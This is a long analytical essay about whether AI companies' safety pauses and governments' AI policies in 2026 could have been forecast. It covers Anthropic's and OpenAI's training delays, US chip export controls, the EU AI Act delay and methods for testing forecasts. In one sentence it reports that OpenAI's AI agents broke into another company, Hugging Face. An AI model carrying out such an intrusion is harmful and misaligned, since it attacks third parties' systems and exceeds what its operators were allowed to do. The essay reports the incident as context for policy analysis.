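Commercial interest explains well enough why Anthropic dropped its promise in February. Its new condition concerned competitors, and a promise to stop is a greater disadvantage when rivals are close. Public scrutiny should have discouraged the change, since a company that openly breaks a safety promise can expect criticism. A forecaster who modelled incentives had a decent chance of predicting this change, but could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the rest of the year.

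OpenAI's August pause looks mainly like a response to new information. The company had found that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a Critical cybersecurity risk, and its rules prescribed a pause in that case. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but said that the break-in had shown how urgent they were. Forlini notes that OpenAI described the pause as "pacing", a word from a public letter that safety experts had signed after the break-in. The letter may have affected how OpenAI presented the pause, but it's less likely to explain the work behind it.

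OpenAI said the new controls would increase the computing power needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%. With a fixed budget, those parts can do about 17% less, which over a year is like losing nearly nine weeks. The permanent controls therefore set the affected training back several times as much each year as the two-week pause that made the headlines. If OpenAI had only wanted to look careful, it could have announced the pause and skipped the controls.

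The September decisions had similar causes, such as the researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. Political pressure was higher by then, and Altman had publicly endorsed pacing, so it would have been embarrassing for OpenAI to carry on as before. But the risk of embarrassment gave OpenAI a reason to do what it had said it would do, which makes a company easier to forecast.

### Anthropic's reasons

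Anthropic's delay is harder to explain because Amodei denies the simplest explanation, that a security incident or a credible concern about one prompted it. He wrote that Anthropic wanted to protect the new model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and improve its alignment (how well it acts as its developers intend). That account may be accurate, but he may also have been responding to the year's events. In his September essay, he had cited both the break-in at Hugging Face and AI's growing part in AI research as reasons to slow down.

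Political pressure also gave Anthropic a reason to slow down. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident at any developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. By November calls for restrictions were growing in Washington, and Anthropic had already signed a voluntary White House accord. A company that expects regulation would like to help design it, and it can ask for a mandatory 60-to-90-day wait more credibly if it is already trying a shorter one. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects in Freedom Bunker's report that rules for frontier developers would let the established companies write the law and keep others out. If he's right, Anthropic had a commercial reason to support such rules as well as a political one.

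Security and commercial interest did too, since Anthropic's model weights are among its most valuable assets. A company about to sell shares would want to protect them even if it didn't care about safety.

Tech Trenches suspects that the stock market listing mattered more. Anthropic had filed its first confidential papers for the listing on 1 June, so every later decision had some connection to it. The blog observes that each of the company's warnings in 2026 came close to a launch or a fundraising round. The first essay came 10 days before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, and the second 11 days after the listing.

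Between 12 September and 30 November, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, published its prospectus, released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and listed its shares. Of those 80 days, 69 were within 11 days of at least one of these events, so a warning published on a random day would have had an 86% chance of falling that close to one. The fact that both essays did is therefore hardly evidence that anyone timed them. Tech Trenches admits that it can't prove anyone did.

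The order of events is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic announced the delay to sell shares. Before the sale, the delay appeared among the risks to the business, which would if anything have discouraged buyers. Amodei presented it as responsible leadership only after the company had the money.

### The share price

Reports of how investors reacted to the second essay differ because they describe different times of day. Tech Trenches says that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of 30 November, while WPXI gives a rise of 15.9%. According to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*, the shares opened at $96.62 and were then trading at $98.85, 7.6% above the previous close of $91.88. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* gives the later price of $106.45.

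Neither figure measures what investors thought of the delay. Anyone who had read the prospectus had known about it for five weeks. An analyst had also just estimated that Anthropic's revenue was growing fast, and MSCI was adding the company to its share indexes at the close of trading that day. Many funds copy those indexes and then have to buy the shares, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German market report, calls the essay the trigger but acknowledges that nobody can show it caused the rise, and says that others had pointed to three days of recovery before it. One of MarketBeat's two automated reports listed the delay as negative news for the shares, and the other listed it as neutral.

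The price of the original offering is better evidence. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had first set, more than three weeks after the prospectus disclosed the delay. Investors were apparently not very worried about it. (They weren't very sure of anything else, either. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) reports that the shares fell below the offer price soon afterwards and then recovered.)

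This makes the delay a weaker signal than Amodei suggests. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and for a company one or two months ahead it could be most of the lead. But Lifland estimates that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If that's roughly right, and investors didn't mind, then a company that cared only moderately about safety could have made the same choice.

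Anthropic's six-week delay in November is also relevant to the incentive models. Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, and in June Tech Trenches dismissed it on the grounds that one of them never would. The November delay had no such condition. One explanation is that Anthropic thinks the risk is high enough to justify slowing down alone, as a firm sometimes does in Fudenberg and Koh's second model. Another is that Anthropic loses little by waiting six weeks. The two explanations would lead to different predictions about a six-month delay, which nobody has tried.

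### Did Anthropic really delay anything?

Tech Trenches objects, more basically, that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day when pretraining starts. Anthropic decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The length of the delay is also vague, since a move "from November to January" of at least six weeks could take up to 13 weeks. Outsiders can't verify the 14-day wait either, because safety work is exempt and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

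The best reply comes from Anthropic's prospectus. According to Tech Trenches, the company told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to guard against the theft of its weights, and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), drawing on Reuters, gives the same account, but its headline calls the delay a pause in training. The difference matters to forecasters because Anthropic postponed a training run rather than stopping one already under way.

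Even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something, because a company can be sued for false statements in its prospectus. That threat is probably weaker here than it sounds. Investors sue when they lose money, and they would have trouble showing that they lost any because a model arrived earlier than the prospectus led them to expect. The law deters Anthropic more from hiding a long delay than from exaggerating a short one. Still, inventing a delay would have meant lying to regulators for a small gain in reputation, five weeks before the company drew attention to it. A real delay, with dates that suit the company, seems much more likely.

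The two documents also differ a little on the reason for the delay. Accounts of the prospectus cite theft, while the essay cites both theft and alignment. Even embedded evaluators could work out how long the delay was only if Anthropic showed them the schedule it had in October.

### Being watched and being predicted

The clearest case of Anthropic changing course because of outside attention involved legislation rather than training. On 16 October, according to Tech Trenches, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have overridden state rules on matters such as incident reporting. It would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only when there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. Critics said it would cancel parts of a California law that Anthropic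 had supported. Two days after the report, an Anthropic policy lead promised to revise the section on state rules. By 30 November, Amodei was writing that federal law should mostly set a minimum standard that states could build on.

Anthropic changed the text in that case in response to exposure, and might have kept the old version if nobody had published it. But it was responding to criticism of something it had already done, and no forecast was involved. The change also brought its private position closer to its public one.

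Amodei is open about wanting people to watch what Anthropic does. In the second essay, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. He says the other companies usually become much more interested in a practice after a few such messages. Unlike Holmes, who had to surprise Moriarty, a developer with this strategy has a reason to be visibly careful and to keep doing what it has become known for.

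Nothing in the record suggests that either company paused, or held off pausing, because of what forecasters expected. A Kalshi contract with $4 of daily trading is unlikely to have changed anyone's plans. Polymarket's 40% got more publicity, but the prospectus that appeared 16 days later already included the delay, and a company does not usually rearrange its largest training run in two weeks because of a betting market. The forecasters failed to anticipate the slowdown mostly because they lacked information that OpenAI had, and perhaps because they gave too little weight to what OpenAI had promised to do with that information.

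Google faced the same public pressure as OpenAI and Anthropic but kept releasing models. It must also have had Amodei's main reason for concern, because one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. This suggests that pressure on the whole industry wasn't enough to slow a developer down, and that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down because of what they had learned from their own models or because of who ran the companies. But Anthropic also kept releasing models until 9 November, and outsiders know about the training run it delayed only because it told them, so Google could have postponed one without their knowing.

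## Whether governments' conduct on AI has been predictable

A government can change its policy with a single order, classify its reasons and reverse the policy a year later. Companies have less freedom because their contracts and accounts constrain them. American controls on chip exports are the best test of forecasts about how states behave, because the rules contain exact numbers and the US government has been changing them for four years.

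### How Nvidia fitted its chips to the rule

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the best AI chips to China, and it normally refused them. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Its link ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, and it could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992.

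A chip that failed either test was exempt from the rule. About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It then did the same to the newer H100 and called the result the H800. Both modified chips kept the full processing power of the originals.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link test and adopted performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. A score of 4,800 was now enough to trigger the licence requirement. Sellers also had to report weaker chips in a "gray zone" in advance, and for a chip of Nvidia's usual size that zone started at 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below that threshold.

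| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Treatment for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | restricted from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | free until October 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | free until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | restricted, then case by case from January 2026 |

Buyers also adapted. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared new restrictions. Suppose buying a year early wastes 30% of a chip's price through ageing and interest, and going without the chip would cost the buyer 150% of its price. Buying early is then worthwhile if the chance of a ban is above 0.3/1.5, or 20%. The Commerce Department seems to have understood this incentive. It had announced the 2023 rule with a month's notice,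 but within a week it told Nvidia that the restrictions applied immediately.

Anyone who read the rules and knew what Nvidia earned in China could have predicted most of this. The timing of the government's next move was harder to predict. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The H20 stayed on sale for another 16 months, until a different administration restricted it.

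An earlier forecast made the opposite mistake. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he was right about the policy, but it came nearly two years earlier than he predicted.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences to sell H20 chips to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. In July, Nvidia said it had permission to start selling again, according to Mantic's *NVIDIA blocked from selling H20 chips to China at August end?* (2025). The government then asked for 15% of the revenue, though Fortune (2025) reported that the government had published no regulation requiring this.

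In December 2025 Trump went much further and allowed sales of the H200, which scores nearly seven times as high as the H20, in return for a 25% surcharge. Under the formal rule, which followed in January, Commerce would review licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, one condition was that a company couldn't ship more than half as many of these chips to China as it shipped to American customers. The rule covered chips scoring below 21,000, and AMD's competing MI325X scores about 20,900. Commerce had apparently written the rule to fit existing chips, a reversal from 2022, when Nvidia adapted its chips to comply with the rule.

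A model of the United States as a single actor protecting its lead would not have predicted this decision. At a Council on Foreign Relations briefing, a speaker said that the H200 was six times better than the best chip available in China, and that China had no plans to match it for two years. The surcharge doesn't explain the decision either, since a quarter of a few billion dollars is very little to the American government.

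The decision makes more sense as the outcome of a contest within Washington. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months to sell in China, Trump wanted a trade agreement with Xi Jinping, and many members of Congress wanted to keep the chips out. The bargaining model described earlier could represent all of them. But its prediction would have depended on how much weight it gave Huang, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of that weight beforehand.

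### China turns down the chips

In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the US aimed to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* later reported that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting, and that regulators responded by discouraging companies from buying the H20.

When Lutnick, an American official, said China would become dependent on American chips, Beijing responded by discouraging purchases of the H20. This may be the clearest case in the AI race of a state acting to defeat a forecast of its own conduct. But China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years, so it would probably have discouraged the H20 eventually even without his remarks, which affected the timing and tone of its response more than the direction.

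Some analysts had expected the direction governments would take. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written about the H20 decision, argued that the plan to keep China dependent on American chips didn't fit Beijing's drive for self-reliance. After Trump approved the H200, the Council on Foreign Relations warned that China might reject it as it had rejected the H20, and that American policy could reverse. Both warnings were good, but neither included a probability or a date.

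What China actually did was less consistent than a refusal:

- In January 2026, officials told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).
- In late February, an American official told Congress that Nvidia hadn't sold a single H200 to China (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)).
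- In March, there were reports that Beijing had approved imports.
- In May, the United States had cleared ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.
- In August, ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

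By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each. Financial Express also repeats a Reuters report that around 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales for the quarter, which would be only $4,000 for each of those chips, so the two figures are hard to reconcile unless Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold.

PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* suggests that Beijing wanted both the best chips for its AI developers and a protected market for its chip makers. A government with both aims would let in a few foreign chips and adjust the number as its own industry improved. That explanation fits what happened, but it also fits almost any number of chips between zero and the American limit.

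Kalshi offered a contract that would pay if anyone confirmed that even one H200 had reached mainland China before 2027. According to Octagon AI (2026), the price jumped from 7% to 79% on 19 May, shortly after reports of the American approvals. ClearMarket's *Will Nvidia H200 chips be delivered to China before 2027?* gives 65% two weeks later. The August deliveries appear to satisfy the terms, which gives the 7% forecast a Brier score of 0.86 and the 65% forecast a score of 0.12. But traders had spent only about $5,300 on the contract by early June, so one person could have caused the jump. The jump also came while Beijing was still blocking purchases, so the traders may have been right for the wrong reason.

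### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres elsewhere. Commerce restricted this on 16 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese company access to chips with a combined score above 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

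The new limit gives Chinese companies a reason to rent just under 760 chips from each of many data centres. The Commerce Department evidently expected this, because the rule counts chips at linked sites together and covers access through intermediaries. Its officials had learned from the A800 and the H20 to anticipate companies' responses when they wrote rules.

Few people could have predicted the rule from Commerce's recent conduct. In May it had withdrawn a plan for worldwide chip licensing, and the market odds that chip licensing legislation would pass in 2026 fell by 13 points to 29%, according to Prediction Hunt's *AI Chip Export Licensing Drops to 29%*. Those odds would have misled anyone who took them as the probability of tighter controls, because the government could tighten controls without Congress. The rule wasn't really Commerce's idea either, since the Treasury and the National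 Security Council directed the work and wrote it, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The most likely cause was a scandal over chip smuggling. According to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*, Commerce had received a classified warning in May about Megaspeed, a company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. In the autumn the press reported that the department had ignored the smuggling, and a senator demanded an explanation from Lutnick. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes the department as scrambling to show that it was cracking down.

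The rule also came out as Trump was leaving to meet Xi. According to the same report, he often takes or threatens action on technology just before such meetings. A forecaster who knew this habit might have guessed the week of the rule's release without knowing what it would contain.

The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) links the halt to the new rule and to Huang's departure the week before, though Nvidia gave no reason.

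### Trump's guardrails

Policy towards American developers changed more in wording than in substance. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he abolished the existing safety review of powerful models. In June 2026 he signed an order restoring a version of it. PPC Land reports that a draft from May gave the government 90 days to review a model, and that the signed order gave it 30, after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser.

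New information probably prompted the order. Anthropic was then letting only selected partners, such as banks and large technology companies, use its Mythos model (Fortune, 2026), and the order dealt largely with defending computer systems. But lobbying set the length of the review, so a forecaster who had considered only the danger would have expected the stricter version.

In mid-September, Axios reported that Trump thought AI needed only one guardrail, a strong and smart president. Later that month he met Xi in Washington, and they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the country led China by at least a year and gave this lead as a reason not to share. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, the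 leader is more willing to pause than its rival.

On 29 September he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to check compliance, but the accord has no legal force. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice-president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. (The executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents.)

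Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and didn't want AI to carry out major military actions on its own. This extends a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

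The White House gave dates for the accord's commitments after a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It said that the six companies would form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. They would also "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date.

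A persistence forecast that Trump would sign agreements but impose no binding limits on the pace of development would have been right from September to early December, even though his words alone suggested that he had changed his mind about guardrails in two months. His remark about brakes predicted his conduct better than his agreement to guardrails did.

### What *AI 2027* expected of governments

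*AI 2027* is the most detailed published forecast of government behaviour in these years. It predicted that the American government would "wake up" in early 2027, possibly after seeing AI's abilities in cyberwarfare, and would begin to work with the leading companies much as it does with defence contractors. Lifland says in the AXRP interview that he and his co-authors expected companies to help bring this about, because a company caught hiding very capable AI from the government would be in trouble.

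The American government took an interest sooner than the scenario suggests, with the June order and the September accord. The scenario was roughly right about the reason, since both followed alarm about what AI could do to computer systems. It was also roughly right that the companies would be willing to involve the government. OpenAI and Google welcomed the June order, and all the leading American developers signed the accord.

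AI developers' relationship with the armed forces differed from the scenario. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American company, while signing a contract with OpenAI. Prediction markets cited in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gave the designation a 28% chance of surviving. The scenario has one leading developer, which the government gradually embraces, so it doesn't include the government punishing one developer and hiring its rival.

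The forecast for China was less accurate, as the forecasters acknowledged in August 2026. In the scenario, China's leader commits to a national AI push in mid-2026, brings the country's developers together and starts concentrating their computing power at one enormous site. Early the next year, Chinese spies steal the leading American model. China did intervene in its AI industry in the summer of 2026, but the best-documented intervention was to ration Chinese companies' access to better chips, which if anything slowed them down.

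Lifland also says the team tried for a while to write an ending in which governments slowed AI long enough to make it safe, even if making it safe proved difficult, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. Nothing the two governments agreed to in 2026 would have made such an ending much easier to write.

### Europe's slow retreat

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The EU has since postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

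This delay surprised few people who followed the preparations. Companies needed technical standards to show that they complied, and the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. That summer dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause. A European Commission spokesman replied in July that there would be no pause and no grace period, but in November the Commission proposed a delay. It became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have started.

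A forecaster who relied on the statute or the spokesman would have been wrong, but one who assumed that preparations already running late would stay late would have been right. Both are persistence forecasts, the first about the law and the second about the preparations. The policy change did not require anyone to hide anything or outwit anyone.

### Why governments reversed themselves

The table lists the main steps in American chip controls after October 2022, whether each went in the same direction as the one before, and its cause. The causes are judgements, and another reader might choose different steps, so any count of causes is rough.

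| Date | American step | Same direction? | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | restricts the A800 and H800 | yes | Nvidia's redesigns |
| January 2025 | sets limits on chip exports to most countries | yes | chips reaching China through other countries |
| April 2025 | restricts the H20 | yes | Nvidia's redesign and the trade war |
| May 2025 | abandons the January limits | no | a new president |
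| July 2025 | allows the H20 | yes | lobbying and trade talks |
| December 2025 | allows the H200 | yes | lobbying and trade talks |
| November 2026 | restricts rented chips | no | the smuggling scandal |

A forecast that each step would go in the same direction as the last would have been right five times out of seven. The three steps up to April 2025 were mainly responses to companies' workarounds. Domestic politics best explains both changes of direction, in May 2025 and November 2026, and also played a large part in the decisions to sell the H20 and H200.

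Adaptation to a rival's expectations explains much less. The best example is Beijing's reaction to Lutnick, and even that probably brought forward something China would have done anyway. New information mattered most in June 2026, but it rarely seems to have been enough by itself to change policy. The EU, for example, knew for more than a year that its standards were late before it changed the law.

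Governments keep their reasons secret, so some of these changes may have had a strategic purpose that outsiders can't see. A government that tightened its rules to surprise a rival would be happy for everyone to attribute the change to a scandal. But the November rule gave existing arrangements 90 days to comply, which would be odd if the aim was surprise. In the Megaspeed case, it is also unusually easy to distinguish the role of information from that of politics. Commerce had the warning in May and acted in November, so a forecaster who had read the warning would still have had to guess when the press would find out.

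## What evidence would separate the two views

One forecaster could attribute Anthropic's 2026 delay of a training run to news about its models, and another to the company's awareness that people were watching it. Both explanations are easy to come up with afterwards, so to test them, forecasters would have to write down what each one predicts before the next such decision and look for where the predictions differ.

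| What to look at | If actors adapt to being modelled | If shifts come from news or constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | changes follow the publication of a forecast | changes follow incidents, court rulings or shortages, whether or not anyone forecast them |
| Position | conduct clusters just on the favourable side of a measured limit | conduct shifts generally, with no cluster at the limit |
| Publicity | public forecasts change conduct more than sealed ones | publication makes no difference |
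| Who changes | actors that would lose something if the forecast came true | actors that received the news or ran short |
| Better information | helps forecasters little, because actors respond to the better forecast | makes forecasts clearly more accurate |

Timing is the easiest of these to observe but the weakest evidence, because one incident can prompt both a forecast and a change. For example, Polymarket's high odds on a pause by Anthropic and the company's delay both followed a summer of security incidents.

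Knowing how quickly an actor could respond to a forecast helps to show whether the forecast caused a change in its behaviour. *Performative Time-Series Forecasting* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of delay in the Covid pandemic, when alarming forecasts led people to stay at home and deaths fell some time later. It estimates the delay by shifting one series against the other until the two match best. A developer can postpone a release within days of reading a forecast, but it cannot change its data centre capacity that quickly, so a change in capacity within days of a forecast would have another cause.

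### Publishing some forecasts and sealing others

In a cleaner test, a group of forecasters would write pairs of comparable questions about what developers and governments will do, put a probability on each, and toss a coin to decide which forecast in each pair to publish. The group would seal the other by publishing only a code computed from the forecast and some random characters. The code would hide the forecast but let the group prove later that it hadn't changed it. If actors respond to forecasts, the events in the published forecasts should happen more or less often than those in the sealed ones.

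Tossing a coin to decide whether to seal a forecast helps separate the forecast's effect from that of the evidence behind it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that randomising the forecasts can be unacceptable. A bank, for example, can't assign interest rates at random to find out how they affect defaults. Sealing a forecast at random is much less objectionable, though the public might miss a useful warning.

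The main difficulty is getting enough questions. Suppose that publishing a forecast halves the chance of the event, from 30% to 15%. With 20 questions in each half, the difference in event rates between the halves would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so luck could easily hide the effect or produce a similar one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the test would need about 120 questions in each half.

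Finding no difference might also mean only that no important decision-maker read the forecasts. A company that reads a public forecast about its releases may guess the contents of the sealed forecast about its training, which would make the public and sealed halves more alike. The test also can't detect how a government responds to what it thinks a rival government privately expects.

Existing forecasts can't easily replace the experiment. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) notes that donors, journalists and political operatives react to polls, debates and party data as well as to betting odds. Isolating the effect of the odds would take a natural experiment, in which something unrelated to the candidates' real chances moves the odds. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) studies betting markets on whether people will achieve their own goals, where those people can watch the odds. The crowds overestimated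 how often people succeed. They may have been too optimistic, or high odds may have made people complacent. It is hard to tell which without similar markets whose odds are hidden from the people being bet on.

### Scoring the turning points

Forecasters could also compare each model with the persistence forecast on turning points alone. But this would ignore false alarms, and so favour a forecaster who predicts a break every month.

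In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show how badly this can go wrong. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a bell curve whose centre varied from case to case. One forecaster always knew the centre, another always said zero, and a third added 2.5 to the correct centre.

| Forecaster | Average squared error, all cases | Average squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
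|---|---|---|
| Knows the centre | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always says zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Adds 2.5 to the centre | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The forecaster who always exaggerated was by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives an everyday example in which people ask whether the forecast was good only after a shop sells out of strawberries by midday. Forecasters who know people will judge them this way have a reason to exaggerate.

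The remedy is to choose the cases by what people knew beforehand. For instance, the test could cover every month after a serious security incident and every month in which at least one competing model's forecast probability of a break was 20% or more. Only some of those months would contain a break, so false alarms would count against the models.

The organisers also need to choose the scoring rule before anyone submits a forecast. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (Bracher, Rüter and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the first VIEWS competition on armed conflict. To reward forecasters for getting the direction right, one of the competition's scores added a penalty for predicting a rise in deaths when they fell, or a fall when they rose. The no-change model beat every entry on this score because it never predicts a change and so never incurs the penalty.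 For 2017 to 2019, it scored 0.374 and the organisers' combined forecast scored 0.385 (lower is better). On average squared error, the combined forecast did better, with 0.559 against 0.800. Bracher and colleagues then adjusted a very simple model to suit the direction score, and it scored 0.363, better than both.

A model that did well on a fair version of this test would refute the claim that nobody can anticipate turning points. But as the missed recessions illustrate, a poor result would not show that actors had adapted to the model.

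### Naming the trigger in advance

A forecaster who thinks that news drives these decisions should be able to name the relevant news in advance. The forecaster could give a 60% chance that a developer will pause within two months if it finds that a model has reached its highest risk level, and a 3% chance otherwise, instead of a single 10% chance of a pause this year. If pauses kept following the named triggers, that would be much stronger evidence for this view than causes identified afterwards.

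*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that making a forecast conditional can also keep it from being self-defeating. In its example, a government imposes social distancing if a forecaster gives a wave of Covid more than a 50% chance, and distancing always prevents the wave. Every unconditional forecast of the wave is then wrong. But the forecaster can correctly say that the wave will come without distancing and won't come with it, and publishing this doesn't make it false.

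This works because the forecast is conditional on the government's decision and affects the wave only through that decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that a forecaster who knows only which things can influence which needs this property to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. The forecast about a pause lacks it, because a developer could read that it will probably pause after a bad test result and carry on for that reason. Naming the trigger therefore tests whether news matters, but doesn't rule out a response to the forecast itself. Sealing half of the conditional forecasts would help address this problem.

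Forecasters also can't score a conditional forecast if its condition never occurs. If no model reaches the highest risk level, the 60% forecast will remain untested.

### Looking for bunching at a limit

Bunching is an unusual concentration of cases just on the favourable side of a limit. Nvidia's chips for China are an example, but an economist would want to know how many cases would have been there without the limit.

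Suppose a law imposes extra duties on AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The economist sorts models into bands by how much they used, and fits a smooth curve to the bands well away from the limit. The curve gives an estimate of how many models each band near the limit would have contained without the law. These numbers are invented:

| Compute as a share of the limit | Models expected from the curve | Models observed |
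|---|---|---|
| 70–80% | 12 | 12 |
| 80–90% | 11 | 11 |
| 90–100% | 10 | 19 |
| 100–110% | 9 | 2 |
| 110–120% | 8 | 6 |
| 120–130% | 7 | 7 |

The excess mass, B, is the number of models observed just below the limit minus the number expected there, 19 − 10 = 9. The missing mass, M, is the number expected just above the limit minus the number observed there, (9 − 2) + (8 − 6) = 9. The two match, as they should if developers shrank nine models to avoid the law. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) sets out the usual assumptions behind the estimate, which are that people move cases in only one direction and not very far, and that the numbers would otherwise have changed smoothly across the limit.

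Japan's fuel economy rules, for example, gave heavier cars easier targets, with the target dropping in steps at particular weights. The economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee reported in 2018 that cars bunched at weights just heavy enough to qualify for an easier target. They estimated that manufacturers had made about 10% of cars heavier, by about 110 kilograms on average. The rules were intended to save fuel, but they encouraged companies to build heavier cars, which generally use more fuel.

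Bunching can also have innocent causes, such as a preference for round numbers. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026), a study of Colombian government contracts, separates rounding from the effect of legal limits on contract size. Multiples of one million pesos account for 28% of its sample, but the limits change every January and depend on the agency's budget, so only a spike caused by a limit should move with it. Legal limits on training compute are often round numbers, such as 10^26 operations, so an economist studying AI would need a similar check.

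There may also be too few AI models or chips near any limit to fit a curve. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) explains that even with plenty of data, the shape of the curve in the region where people have moved is an assumption, because nobody observes what they would have done without the limit. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) suggests borrowing the shape from another group or period with a different limit. According to *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026), a common way of calculating the margin of error gives zero when an economist finds no bunching. That is far too narrow for a small sample, because even if three developers were expected to move a model below the limit, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none.

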